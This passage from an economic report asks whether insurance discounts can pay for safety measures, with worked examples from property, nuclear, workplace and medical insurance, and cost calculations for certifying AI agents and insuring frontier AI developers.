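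The insurer gets more of the benefit from sprinklers in a warehouse, since a single fire can destroy millions of dollars' worth of insured stock. If the owner pays an illustrative $100,000 a year for property insurance, a 20% discount would cover the cost of a $200,000 sprinkler system in ten years.

Fire-rating schedules apply discounts to whole towns. As Trout and colleagues describe, the Insurance Services Office scores each American community from 0 to 105.5 on its emergency communications, fire department and water supply. Property insurers charge lower premiums in communities with better ratings. A similar schedule uses more than 1,200 pieces of data to grade how well a community adopts and enforces modern building codes.

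Homeowners can earn this discount only collectively, as a town. Suppose 10,000 households each pay $1,500 a year for insurance, and a better fire rating would lower their premiums by 5%. Together they would save $750,000 a year, enough to pay for several firefighters. The town would still have to collect the money through taxes, because the savings go to residents rather than to the fire department, which has to pay for the improvements.

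Trout and colleagues consider the schedules a model for AI insurance and say the discounts exist because the schedules work. They cite an estimate by the National Institute of Building Sciences that adopting up-to-date building codes yields $11 of benefits for every $1 of cost. The estimate is good evidence for the codes, but it doesn't show that discounts persuaded towns to adopt them. The $11 also covers benefits to society that go far beyond lower premiums.

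### Stronger roofs in Alabama

Alabama offers the best evidence on property discounts because the state has combined them with grants, and a hurricane has since tested the result. FORTIFIED is a voluntary building standard from the Insurance Institute for Business & Home Safety, an insurer-funded research body. The basic level requires builders to seal the joints in the wooden roof deck, use nails that are harder to pull out and strengthen the roof's edges. Higher levels add protection for windows, doors and the structure. An independent evaluator checks the work, and the owner has to renew the certificate every five years.

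Alabama law requires insurers to give certified homes a discount on the part of the premium that covers wind damage. The discounts run from roughly 20% to 55%, depending on the level of certification. The state also uses fees on insurers to fund grants of up to $10,000 towards retrofitting existing homes.

How quickly the discount repays the owner depends mostly on whether the house needs a new roof anyway. In the illustrative figures below, a coastal owner pays $2,400 a year for wind cover, an inland owner pays $600, and both get a 30% discount.

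| Situation | Cost to the owner | Yearly saving | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast, roof already due for replacement | $2,000 extra | $720 | 3 years |
| Inland, roof already due for replacement | $2,000 extra | $180 | 11 years |
| Coast, sound roof replaced early, with a $10,000 grant | $5,000 | $720 | 7 years |
| Coast, sound roof replaced early, no grant | $15,000 | $720 | 21 years |

In the first case, the discount alone can pay for the safety measure. In the last, few owners would wait 21 years for the discount to cover the cost, so most would need the grant. Several coastal towns have also written FORTIFIED requirements into their building codes, so much of the new construction there had to meet them whether or not the owner thought the discount was worth it.

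When Hurricane Sally hit the Alabama coast in 2020, FORTIFIED homes were 55% to 74% less likely to have a claim than conventional ones, and their average claim was 14% to 40% smaller. These figures come from an analysis of more than 40,000 insurance policies in the two coastal counties by the University of Alabama's Center for Risk and Insurance Research. The centre estimated that insurers would have paid up to three-quarters less if every house had met the highest FORTIFIED level.

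Owners who choose a stronger roof may also take better care of their houses in other ways, and the result comes from a single hurricane rather than an average year. But the engineering supports it, since the institute can expose full-sized houses to high winds from large fans and see which roofs come off.

An owner may gain more from a higher sale price than from the discount. Awondo and colleagues found that certified homes in Alabama sold for nearly 7% more than similar uncertified homes. On a $250,000 house, that is about $17,500, or roughly 24 years of the illustrative coastal discount. Part of the higher price probably reflects the discount, because buyers will pay more for a house that is cheaper to insure.

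### Nuclear plants: a large percentage of a small bill

Trout and colleagues cite a nuclear insurance discount of up to about 40%, which depends on engineers' safety reports. They take the figure from a 2023 paper by Gudgel on risk management at American nuclear plants. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurers, covers the plants' liability for harm to people and property off site. ANI's *Engineering for Safety* explains that its engineers inspect plants partly to collect information for setting prices.

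In Willis Towers Watson's nuclear insurance podcast *The Atomic Effect* (2026), the ANI engineer Seth Breitmaier says that ANI examines a plant's fire protection, groundwater monitoring, radioactive waste handling and emergency response, among other things. A hazard that the plant has not dealt with properly can affect its engineering rating factor, which in turn can affect its premium. Features unrelated to how carefully the plant is run can also affect the premium, such as a data centre next door, which adds valuable property that could be contaminated.

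The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has put the average liability premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.3 million a year. A 40% difference in that premium would be $520,000. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling electricity at an illustrative $40 per megawatt-hour earns that much in 13 hours. The NRC charges an annual fee of around $5 million per reactor.

Safety upgrades at nuclear plants cost far more than the plants can save each year on liability premiums. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the American nuclear industry spent about $4 billion on emergency equipment and other upgrades, or roughly $65 million for each of some 60 sites. If those upgrades had moved a plant from the worst rating to the best, the liability saving would have taken 125 years to cover their cost. Plants also buy property insurance, mainly from their own mutual insurer. Even if the two premiums together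 were ten times the liability premium and the same 40% saving applied to both, payback would take more than 12 years.

ANI's refund scheme further reduces the discount. According to Breitmaier, ANI holds about 75% of each liability premium in reserve for ten years, then returns part of it. The refund depends on losses across the whole industry. Suppose ANI had no losses and returned the entire reserve in proportion to what each plant had paid. A plant with the worst rating would pay $1.3 million and get $975,000 back, while one with the best rating would pay $780,000 and get back $585,000. Their net costs would differ by only $130,000, ignoring interest.

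The refund gives every plant operator a reason to care about safety at other plants, though one operator's effort has little effect on its own refund. The threat of losing a reactor is a much stronger incentive. At the same electricity price, each day of an unplanned shutdown costs almost $1 million in lost sales, and a serious accident can close the plant permanently.

Trout and colleagues observe that serious incidents have declined sharply since the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and that nuclear insurers now pass less of their risk to reinsurers. The insurers' inspections may well have contributed, but so did the regulator and the industry's own inspectors. The premium difference is too small to have paid for much of the improvement.

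### Workplaces and operating theatres

Workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for injuries at work, is the oldest large experiment in charging companies for their own safety record. Almost every American state makes employers buy it, and it pays whether or not anyone was at fault. Larger employers are subject to experience rating, which adjusts the premium to their past claims. In simplified form,

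adjustment factor = w × (actual losses ÷ expected losses) + (1 − w),

where w is the weight the insurer gives to the company's own record. A large employer has enough claims to reveal something about its safety, so its w is high. A small employer may have no claims for years through luck, so its w is low.

Suppose a factory and a small workshop both install machine guards that halve their losses. The factory pays a premium of $100,000 and has a weight of 0.6, so its factor falls to 0.7 and it saves $30,000 a year. The workshop pays $10,000 and has a weight of 0.1, so its factor falls only to 0.95 and it saves $500 a year.

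The savings also arrive late. The usual American formula uses three years of claims and leaves out the most recent year, so the first reduction comes two years after the guards are installed and the full reduction after four. The factory would recover a $30,000 investment by the end of the fourth year, while the workshop would need nine years to recover $3,000. Under this formula, a company whose AI agent changes every few months would always pay a premium based on claims from older versions.

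Experience rating seems to prevent injuries. Moore and Viscusi (1990), in *Compensation Mechanisms for Job Risks*, estimated that job fatalities in the United States would rise by as much as a third without workers' compensation. That estimate measures the effect of the whole system, in which employers pay for injuries through their premiums, rather than the effect of a discount for buying a particular device. Tompa and colleagues (2007) reviewed the research on insurance and regulation in workplace safety and found moderate evidence that stronger experience rating reduces injuries.

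Injuries may have fallen less than these measurements suggest. Because the premium depends on claims, an employer can also save money by discouraging injured workers from claiming or by contesting their claims. Deaths are hard to hide, so Moore and Viscusi's estimate is less vulnerable to this problem than studies of minor injuries.

Anaesthesia is the most encouraging case. Rising malpractice premiums in the 1970s led insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists to pool confidential claims and study what had gone wrong. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted the resulting practices. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients to 1 in 100,000, and the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%.

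The discount could have paid for the monitors. On an illustrative premium of $20,000, a 20% reduction saves $4,000 a year, enough to cover a $5,000 patient monitor in 15 months. But doctors had other strong reasons to use the monitors, including professional standards and concern for their patients. Anaesthetic drugs and training also improved over the same period. The claims data were probably worth more than the discount, because they showed doctors which mistakes were killing patients.

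### The case against insurers as regulators

*The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), by the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, gives the fullest sceptical account. It argues that examples of discounts and inspections do not prove that insurance reduces harm overall, because insurance also creates moral hazard. Even the retention, which makes customers careful by leaving them to pay part of any loss, is in their view better described as an absence of insurance.

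Insurers also have commercial reasons to do less to prevent losses than they could. Monitoring costs money, and an insurer that finds a better safety practice cannot stop its competitors from recommending it. Customers may resent the interference, and an insurer that gives bad safety advice may face a lawsuit. An insurer that wants to grow quickly can charge too little and hope that the claims come later.

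Trout disagrees with much of the sceptics' conclusion but cites many studies that support it. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful, which increases traffic deaths. Baker and Griffith (2006) found that insurers of company directors often fail to take steps that could meaningfully limit misconduct. Insurance leads to even less prevention when customers are small, because inspecting a business that pays a $5,000 premium can cost more than the inspection saves in claims.

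A liability insurer can also save money without making anyone safer, by reducing what courts make its customers pay rather than the harm they cause. Talesh (2015) studied insurance against employees' discrimination claims and found that insurers mostly coached employers in how to avoid being sued. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that the lawyers cyber insurers bring in after a breach sometimes keep damaging findings out of written reports. That protects the customer in court but makes it harder for its engineers to learn what went wrong. According to Breitmaier, ANI's inspections aim both to make claims less likely and to ensure that ANI can defend against them. Good records can serve both aims, but an insurer would want to be able to defend against claims even if that did nothing to make them less likely.

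In *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?*, Woods and Moore (2020) examined three ways cyber insurers might improve security: assessing customers, prescribing controls and helping after an attack. They identified market pressures that limit how well each works. The industry's delay in requiring MFA fits their argument. Talesh and Cunningham (2021) reached a harsher conclusion about insurers' use of new technology and data, calling the effect on insurers' behaviour "largely symbolic".

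Trout and colleagues reply that cyber insurance has an unusual handicap because it can increase the threat as well as reduce the victim's care. A criminal who knows that an insurer will pay the ransom has more reason to attack. AI accidents, such as an agent inventing a refund policy, involve no attacker who could respond to the insurance, so it is fair to expect better results for them, though not for criminals' use of AI. Trout and colleagues also argue that AI insurers can learn from cyber insurers' mistakes by setting minimum standards and sharing data early. Competition makes data sharing difficult, as they acknowledge, because an insurer that has paid for good data would rather keep it to itself.

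Their lead author, Trout, works for AIUC, which would gain if insurers rewarded testing. Trout also wrote *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* alone, and has said that this research was complete before joining AIUC and that the company did not fund it. The article is more cautious, predicting that insurance has limited scope to improve safety where a product harms its own customers, because companies' fear of losing them already encourages care. It predicts more scope for rare catastrophes that harm outsiders.

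In an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) accepts that pricing, monitoring and the other standard tools will not by themselves make companies as careful as society would want. Trout instead places hope in safety research, shared guidance and pressure for stricter rules. The sceptics and Trout, their main opponent, therefore disagree much more about insurance than about discounts.

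### Where the discount was enough

The table uses the illustrative premiums and costs from the examples above. The payback times assume the insurer gives the stated discount every year. They leave out any losses the owner would otherwise have borne.

| Safety measure | Cost | Yearly saving | Payback from the discount | What it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia monitor | $5,000 | $4,000 | 15 months | Discount could repay it alone |
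| Stronger coastal roof, when replacement is due | $2,000 | $720 | 3 years | Discount could repay it, but the law requires the discount |
| Machine guards in a large factory | $30,000 | $30,000, after a delay | 4 years | Premium saving could repay them alone |
| Stronger coastal roof, replaced early | $15,000 | $720 | 21 years | Grant needed |
| Home sprinklers | $2,700 | $105 | 26 years | Building rules in some states |
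| Better town fire service | Varies | $750,000 across 10,000 homes | Varies | Public spending needed |
| MFA and intruder detection, 50 employees | $6,800 a year | $1,250 | Never | Insurers came to require MFA |
| Machine guards in a small workshop | $3,000 | $500, after a delay | 9 years | Saving trivial |
| Nuclear safety upgrades | $65 million | $520,000 at most, on liability cover | 125 years | Saving trivial; regulation and the plant's own losses mattered more |

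## Do the sums work for a company that sells or uses AI agents?

Discounts could pay for anaesthesia monitors and some coastal roofs because they cost little compared with the premiums. But for most companies that sell or use AI agents, the certificate alone probably costs more than the whole AI insurance policy.

### Three worked cases

In the first case, a start-up sells one customer-service agent. In the second, a mid-sized vendor sells several agents under a single certificate. In the third, a large enterprise runs many agents in its own business and certifies three of them.

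The premiums come from AgentInsured's *AI Liability Insurance Pricing in 2026*, which gives €5,000 to €25,000 a year for companies with up to five agents, €25,000 to €120,000 for those with six to 25, and €120,000 to more than €400,000 for the largest users. AgentInsured calls these figures illustrative. The cases use round dollar amounts near the middle of each range. For costs, they use estimates from earlier in the report, with the lowest and highest applied to a small vendor and the middle one to a large deployer.

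| | Start-up | Mid-sized vendor | Large enterprise | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI premium | $15,000 | $75,000 | $250,000 | Illustrative, within AgentInsured's ranges |
| Saving at 10% | $1,500 | $7,500 | $25,000 | Calculated |
| Saving at 25% | $3,750 | $18,750 | $62,500 | Calculated |
| Saving at 40% | $6,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 | Calculated |
| Certificates and audits | $20,000 | $100,000 | $310,000 | Illustrative, within the range AIUC's co-founder confirmed |
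| Engineering and human review | $20,000 | $250,000 | $590,000 | Illustrative |
| Total cost | $40,000 | $350,000 | $900,000 | Calculated |
| Fee test | Fails | Fails | Fails | At all three discounts |
| Engineering test | Fails | Fails | Fails | At all three discounts |

AgentInsured also puts the discount for certification at 10 to 25 percentage points, though it promotes one of the certificates it says qualify. Even with a 40% discount, each premium would have to be more than three times as large for the savings to cover the certificates and audits. Larger companies do no better, because the cost of certificates and audits rises along with the premium. Kvist told The Cognitive Revolution that AIUC charges more for products with a larger "risk surface", which also raises the premium.

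The start-up's cost estimate is optimistic. For ISO/IEC 42001, CertBetter's *ISO 42001 Cost* says most organisations spend two to three times the audit fee on implementation. At that ratio, the start-up would pay $60,000 to $80,000 for the audit and implementation together.

On the margin test, a 25% discount changes the start-up's decision only if its other returns are between $36,250 and $40,000. If companies' other returns were equally likely to be anything from zero to twice the cost of the safety work, the discount would change the decision of only 3% to 5% of them. It could still prompt many more to take cheap steps, such as capping refunds.

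### What would change the result?

The table below shows how much of the yearly cost a 25% discount covers under different assumptions. The second row spreads the engineers' time over three years. The third also adds the cost of repairs after each quarterly retest, using illustrative figures of one engineer-week per quarter for the start-up, two for the mid-sized vendor and three for the enterprise. The last row doesn't change the costs but applies the discount to the company's whole insurance programme.

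| | Start-up | Mid-sized vendor | Large enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 9% | 5% | 7% |
| Engineering spread over three years | 14% | 9% | 8% |
| The same, with quarterly repairs | 8% | 7% | 8% |
| Discount on the whole programme | 25% | 13% | 139% |

Spreading the cost over three years helps only a little, because the company buys a new certificate every year and pays for human review throughout. Three years is also a long time to expect a safeguard to last when the agent may run on a different model within months.

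One company's audit can reduce the cost for others. ElevenLabs says agents built on its certified platform are up to 75% of the way to certification. If that cut the start-up's engineering work by three-quarters, its total cost would fall to $25,000, and a 40% discount would cover 24% of that. The fee would probably fall by less, since AIUC still has to test the new agent.

The sums look much better if the vendor's customers also get discounts. Suppose the mid-sized vendor has 100 customers, each paying $25,000 for AI cover, and their insurers take 25% off for using a certified agent. Together the customers save $625,000 a year, well above the vendor's $350,000 cost. But the vendor receives some of that money only if it can raise its prices, and insurers would have to give discounts for a supplier's certificate. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers look at the standards the policyholder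 itself has met. The discount might also be smaller, because the vendor's agent may be a small part of each customer's AI risk.

For the whole-programme row, *How Much Does Startup Insurance Really Cost by Stage?* gives typical prices from Corgi, an insurer of start-ups. A seed-stage company pays $2,000 to $4,000 for its basic package, so a $15,000 AI policy would cost several times as much as all its other insurance. A company that has raised its first large investment round pays $10,000 to $25,000 or more, and a later-stage one pays $30,000 to over $100,000. The table adds $25,000 to the start-up's AI premium and $100,000 to the mid-sized vendor's. It assumes, purely for illustration, that the enterprise spends $5 million in total, including its AI policy.

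The enterprise's 139% depends on getting 10% off its whole $5 million insurance programme, which an insurer that breaks even could not offer. AI cover is 5% of the $5 million. If AI also causes 5% of the expected losses, and testing prevents a quarter of those, the programme's expected losses fall by 1.25%. That supports a discount of at most $62,500, the same as 25% off the AI policy alone. To justify 10% off the whole programme, AI would have to cause 40% of its expected losses. An insurer might still offer more than $62,500 if it thought that companies with certified agents were careful about everything else too.

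A finance department might also struggle to notice the discount. SecurityBrief UK's *Cyber premiums fall but claims may fuel 2027 rebound* (2026) reports that the broker Lockton's clients paid an average of 11% less for cyber insurance, mainly because insurers were competing for business. A similar fall across the enterprise's programme would save it $550,000 without any AI certificate. Careful companies probably get more of these reductions. A Founder Shield broker quoted in Harvey's *Technology Insurance Pricing Trends 2026* says price breaks go only to customers with strong security controls and few past claims.

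The discount doesn't cover the start-up's costs even when every assumption is favourable. If the start-up builds on a certified platform, spreads the engineering cost over three years and gets 40% off its whole $40,000 insurance programme, it saves $16,000 a year against an annual cost of about $21,700.

### How much is worth spending to prevent losses?

So far the calculation has compared safety spending with the premium. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend compared with the losses it expects. In their model, L is the cost of a successful attack times the probability that someone attempts one. The company's vulnerability, v, is the probability that an attempt succeeds, so its expected loss is v × L. Spending z dollars on security lowers the vulnerability to S(z), and the company chooses z to maximise

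net benefit = (v − S(z)) × L − z.

The company should keep spending until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb studied two broad families of functions for S(z), both with diminishing returns, and showed that the best z never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss in either family.

The second family shows most clearly where the 37% comes from. In that family, each extra dollar removes the same fraction, k, of whatever risk remains. If E is the expected loss before any spending, the best amount to spend works out as

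z ÷ E = ln(kE) ÷ kE.

The company should spend nothing if security is ineffective (kE below 1), and only a little if it is very effective, because a little spending then removes most of the risk. The best level of spending peaks between these cases at 1/e, or 36.8%, of the expected loss, where it removes 63% of that loss.

The best amount to spend is often much lower. With one set of Gordon and Loeb's parameters for the first family, a company with an expected loss of $200,000 should spend about $41,400, or 21% of that loss, which cuts the expected loss to $141,400.

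To apply the limit to the three cases, we need their expected losses. Aon's *Cyber and E&O* gives a loss ratio of 48.9% for American cyber insurers in 2024. If AI insurers have the same ratio, the start-up's insurer expects to pay about $7,300 a year in claims. Cyber insurance covers 28% of losses in the average breach, so if AI insurance is similar, the start-up's total expected loss is about $26,000 a year.

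| | Start-up | Mid-sized vendor | Large enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expected loss per year | $26,000 | $131,000 | $437,000 |
| Gordon and Loeb's limit (37%) | $10,000 | $48,000 | $161,000 |
| Cost of the safety work | $40,000 | $350,000 | $900,000 |

In all three cases the work costs more than the entire expected loss, so even preventing every loss would not pay for it, whatever the shape of S(z).

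The premiums may understate the risk, because insurers have little data on AI. The Geneva Association (2026) puts the median annual loss from a cybersecurity breach at nearly $3 million. For the start-up, spending $40,000 would fall within the 37% limit only if its expected loss were at least about $109,000 a year, equivalent to a 3.6% annual chance of a $3 million loss. Its risk could be that high, but a young company that owed $3 million would probably go bankrupt and leave its victims with most of the loss. The enterprise could pay, but its annual chance of such a loss would have to be at least 82% to justify spending $900,000.

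### Where the 37% limit may fail for AI

Gordon and Loeb assume that a company can buy security a dollar at a time, but a certificate has a fixed fee. They note that a fixed cost raises the limit by that cost divided by the expected loss. The start-up's $20,000 fee would raise its limit from 37% to 113%, so on losses alone it should not buy the certificate. It should instead fix the most dangerous faults without paying for an audit.

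The 37% figure also depends on how risk falls as spending rises. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* gives examples that satisfy all the original conditions but make it worth spending up to 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition raises this to nearly 100%. The examples start from threats that a company can eliminate completely at a known price. AI agents face some threats like this. If an agent loses its permission to issue refunds, nobody can trick it into issuing one, and the whole change may be worth paying for.

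*Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) credits Baryshnikov with a general proof of the 37% rule in 2012. But *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) points out that the rule assumes a company will find the best set of measures for any budget. That seems a demanding assumption for AI agents, because nobody has the claims data to show which safeguards work best.

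Attackers can also respond to a company's defences, which Gordon and Loeb leave out. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a rational attacker and finds that a company may do best to spend as much as the full potential loss on defence. This matters when criminals try to manipulate an agent with hidden instructions, but much less when an agent invents a refund policy by accident.

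Two further assumptions make the limit too low for some companies. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses and assume that the company is risk-neutral, so it treats a 1% chance of losing $10 million the same as a certain loss of $100,000. A company that fears ruin should spend more. The model also counts only the company's own losses. When Gordon and colleagues later added harm to others, the best amount of spending for society rose by up to 37% of that harm. No discount would pay for this extra spending unless the company were liable for the harm.

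The model also complicates the choice of which agents to test first. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, companies with several agents typically begin with those that have the most autonomy, the most sensitive data or the worst possible failures. Under Gordon and Loeb's second family of functions, however, protecting an extremely vulnerable system can cost more than it is worth. In one of their examples, the company should spend nothing if an attack has more than about a 70% chance of success. If anyone can trick an agent, taking away its permissions may be a better use of money than months of testing.

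### What else does the company gain?

Preventing failures also spares the company losses that insurance does not cover, which may be more common than insured ones. Dattani told The Cognitive Revolution that small companies were typically losing thousands or tens of thousands of dollars to AI failures, and that insurers might never see these losses. Many would fall within a policy's retention, the part of a loss that the company pays itself.

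If testing prevents a quarter of all losses, and insurance covers 28% of them, the uninsured savings are slightly larger than a 25% discount.

| Yearly return | Start-up | Mid-sized vendor | Large enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% discount | $4,000 | $19,000 | $63,000 |
| Uninsured losses avoided | $5,000 | $24,000 | $79,000 |
| Further return needed to cover the cost | $32,000 | $308,000 | $759,000 |

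Suppose testing works far better and prevents 90% of losses, matching the reduction in test failures that AIUC says it often sees. The start-up would then avoid about $17,000 in uninsured losses. With a 40% discount, its total return would be $23,000, still well below the $40,000 cost.

Extra sales can close the gap much more easily. The start-up would need only one more contract that earns $32,000 a year in profit. The mid-sized vendor would need seven, at $50,000 of profit each. The enterprise mostly uses its agents instead of selling them, so it gains if testing lets it start using them sooner. If its agents save $10 million a year, starting one month earlier brings a one-time gain of about $830,000.

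Some sellers seem to think about insurance in this way too. Labenz asked Andrew Lee, whose product Tasklet lets AI agents automate office work, whether he would buy AI insurance. Lee said he would, if only to show the policy to large prospective customers, although Tasklet's agents had not behaved strangely so far. Kvist says AI companies are "really willing to pay" for an additional certificate covering one customer's deployment, because it can help them win a contract. Both remarks come from The Cognitive Revolution, whose host, Labenz, has invested in AIUC.

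Insurance sellers describe the same motive. Corgi says its basic package "unlocks your first major contracts", and Vouch says that signing a large client can force a young AI company to buy cover earlier than it otherwise would. Both companies profit if vendors believe this, but they also know why their customers call. If a lower price were the main attraction of testing, their advertising would probably emphasise it.

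### What ElevenLabs and UiPath say they gained

ElevenLabs announced its AI insurance policy on February 11, 2026. Its voice agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories to earn the certificate behind the policy. ElevenLabs says the certificate and insurance give large companies the confidence to use its agents in critical work and help customers move from pilot projects to full deployment. One customer, whose agent answers property inquiries around the clock, earned its own certificate in four weeks with help from ElevenLabs' engineers.

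The announcement gives no premium, discount or sales figure. It says large companies are adopting the agents faster, but not whether the certificate caused this. A discount can hardly have mattered much to ElevenLabs. According to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, the company was worth $11 billion and had just raised $500 million. A 40% discount on a $400,000 premium would save it $160,000, or 0.03% of that $500 million.

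ElevenLabs has a stronger reason to want the certificate. It sells a platform on which other companies build agents, and it now offers those companies a faster route to certification. One set of safeguards can therefore help sell the platform to many customers, which spreads the cost of the safeguards across many sales.

UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, announced its certification on March 9, 2026. UiPath (2026) says outside testers put three of its products through more than 2,000 risk scenarios. Its chief information security officer says customers get independent confirmation that the agents protect their data and stay within approved limits. UiPath helped write the standard, so it also has an interest in the standard's success.

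UiPath's press release mentions insurance only in a description of AIUC's business, and announces no policy or discount. UiPath may have negotiated a better price privately, but it evidently thought customers and investors would care more about the certificate. Like ElevenLabs, UiPath does not say whether any customer bought more because of it.

### Do certificates really bring in sales?

Goldman (2025) reports in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that Kvist compares AIUC-1 to SOC 2, which gave start-ups a way to show large customers that they were secure. Start-ups commonly pay $40,000 or more for their first SOC 2 audit, although few could recover that through lower insurance premiums. This suggests that they expect the audit report to win or keep customers, though they may be wrong.

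Better evidence comes from ISO 9001, an older standard for quality management. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared certified companies in California with similar uncertified ones. After certification, the certified companies had faster sales growth and were more likely to survive. Matching the companies removes many of the obvious differences between them, but ambitious managers may have chosen both to seek a certificate and to expand.

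Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme links a basic security certificate to both sales and insurance. The government has required the certificate for some of its contracts since 2014, so for those suppliers the sales benefit is certain. The smallest companies pay only a few hundred pounds, and many small companies get a modest amount of cyber insurance with the certificate at no extra charge. The government says organisations with the scheme's controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. Careful organisations are more likely to apply, so the controls probably explain only part of the difference. An AI certificate would need to become far cheaper before an insurer could bundle it with a policy like this.

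Private buyers may be moving in the same direction. According to IT Brief New Zealand, independent certification has become a common requirement for suppliers of automation and AI products. If so, the first certified vendor can win contracts from its competitors. Once all its competitors are certified, having a certificate no longer brings extra business, but a vendor without one loses sales. The prospect of winning or losing sales is a much stronger incentive than saving $4,000 on a premium, and it applies even to a vendor that never buys AI insurance.

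### Will vendors look for the cheapest certificate?

A vendor that wants a certificate mainly for sales has reason to buy the cheapest one its customers will accept, and a premium discount does little to change this. For example, if a more thorough audit cost an extra $10,000 and raised the start-up's discount from 10% to 25%, the start-up would save only $2,250 more on its premium.

AIUC's process limits how far a vendor can cut corners. Sensiba says auditors must review the agent's working code, settings and logs. A vendor also cannot avoid AIUC's own tests by choosing a lenient auditor. But Kvist says the standard is largely about disclosure and often leaves customers to decide whether a safeguard is good enough. A hospital that reads the full report can reject an agent that a shop would accept, but a purchasing department that only checks that a report exists will treat strong and weak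 safeguards as equal.

Labenz raised the harder problem of the certifier's own incentives. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies competed for business from the companies whose bonds they rated, and some gave good ratings to bad bonds. Kvist replied that insurance gives AIUC a reason to be strict, and Dattani said that insurers would pay AIUC according to the profit on its policies, so large claims would cut its income.

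The strength of that incentive depends on how AIUC's income divides between certificates and insurance. In the start-up's case, AIUC might earn $20,000 from the certificate and, at an illustrative 10% of the premium, $1,500 from the policy. It would lose far more by refusing the certificate than from a bad year on that policy. Kvist's other point, that insurers would stop working with AIUC after enough large losses, is more persuasive. Neither restraint applies directly when a company buys the certificate without a policy, because AIUC then faces no claims and risks only its reputation.

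## Do the sums work for the companies that build frontier models?

A premium discount looks more likely to fund safety work at a frontier developer than at a start-up. An outside assessment of a new model probably costs a few million dollars at most, and a company with billions in revenue might well pay a larger premium than that. But the assessment is a small part of what a developer spends on safety, and the insurer pays for only a small part of the harm the developer might cause.

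### How much of the risk do developers insure?

Frontier developers disclose little about their insurance. The best-known figure comes from the Financial Times, which reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. One person who knew the policy told the newspaper that the true figure was much lower. OpenAI had also considered self-insuring by setting aside investors' money to pay claims.

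Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026, and had to disclose its risks to investors. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, quotes Anthropic's warning that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic also says the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident. Neither company's premium seems to be public.

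Copyright claims have already exceeded what insurance will pay. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to authors who had sued it for pirating half a million books. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not fully cover the settlement, which was five times OpenAI's reported insurance limit. Music publishers are now seeking more than $3 billion from Anthropic over more than 20,000 songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*. That is about $150,000 a song, the most that American law allows for deliberate infringement.

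Anthropic can pay claims of this size itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company has $131 billion on hand, so the settlement was equivalent to about 1% of that. Anthropic reported an $80.7 billion loss for the first half of 2026, but Mowshowitz attributes this to an accounting adjustment as its shares rose in value. But Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing, so it could not spend the whole $131 billion on claims without disrupting its business.

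A developer pays for losses above its policy limit itself, up to what it can afford. A premium discount adds no incentive to prevent these losses, because a self-insured developer that prevents a $1 billion judgment already saves the full $1 billion.

### How large would the premium have to be?

If OpenAI's reported $300 million limit cost $30,000 per million of coverage, near the top of the range that AgentInsured's figures imply for large deployers, the premium would be $9 million and a 25% discount would save $2.25 million a year. At an illustrative $100,000 per million, which may be more realistic for such an unusual customer, the premium would be $30 million and the saving $7.5 million.

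In the middle case from the earlier cost estimates, tests and audits cost $1 million per model release, or $3 million including repairs. A developer with four releases a year would spend $4 million on tests and audits, or $12 million including repairs. A $7.5 million saving would therefore pass the fee test, which no vendor or deployer in the worked cases passed, but fail the engineering test.

Even that result depends on whether the insurer can afford a 25% discount. Red teaming doesn't prevent copyright suits over training data. If half of the expected claims concern copyright, and testing prevents a quarter of the rest, the insurer can afford a discount of at most 12.5%. This would save $3.75 million, slightly less than the tests and audits cost. Sellers also mentions Anthropic's rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance, which mainly covers claims against a company's leaders.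 Testing a model's behaviour would probably reduce that premium only a little.

The premium would have to be much larger for a discount to fund a safety programme rather than a few assessments. Developers' safety budgets are hard to compare, because the same training can make a model both safer and more useful. Insurance Journal's *Nvidia Pledges $250 Million to UK AI Safety Research* (2026) provides one public yardstick. It reports that Nvidia pledged computing worth $250 million over five years to British research on AI security. Nvidia is a chipmaker, and its gift would not earn any developer a discount, but the average of $50 million a year is a plausible budget for a substantial testing programme.

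Another yardstick is 1% of Anthropic's revenue. Mowshowitz puts revenue at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, so 1% would be about $670 million a year at that rate. The 1% is illustrative, and Anthropic may spend much more or less on safety. The table's last column assumes that each $1 million of cover costs $100,000.

| Annual safety cost | Break-even premium at 10% | At 25% | At 40% | Limit needed at 25% |
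|---|---|---|---|---|
| One release, middle case: $3 million | $30 million | $12 million | $7.5 million | $120 million |
| Nvidia's pledge: $50 million | $500 million | $200 million | $125 million | $2 billion |
| Four releases, high case: $58 million | $580 million | $230 million | $145 million | $2.3 billion |
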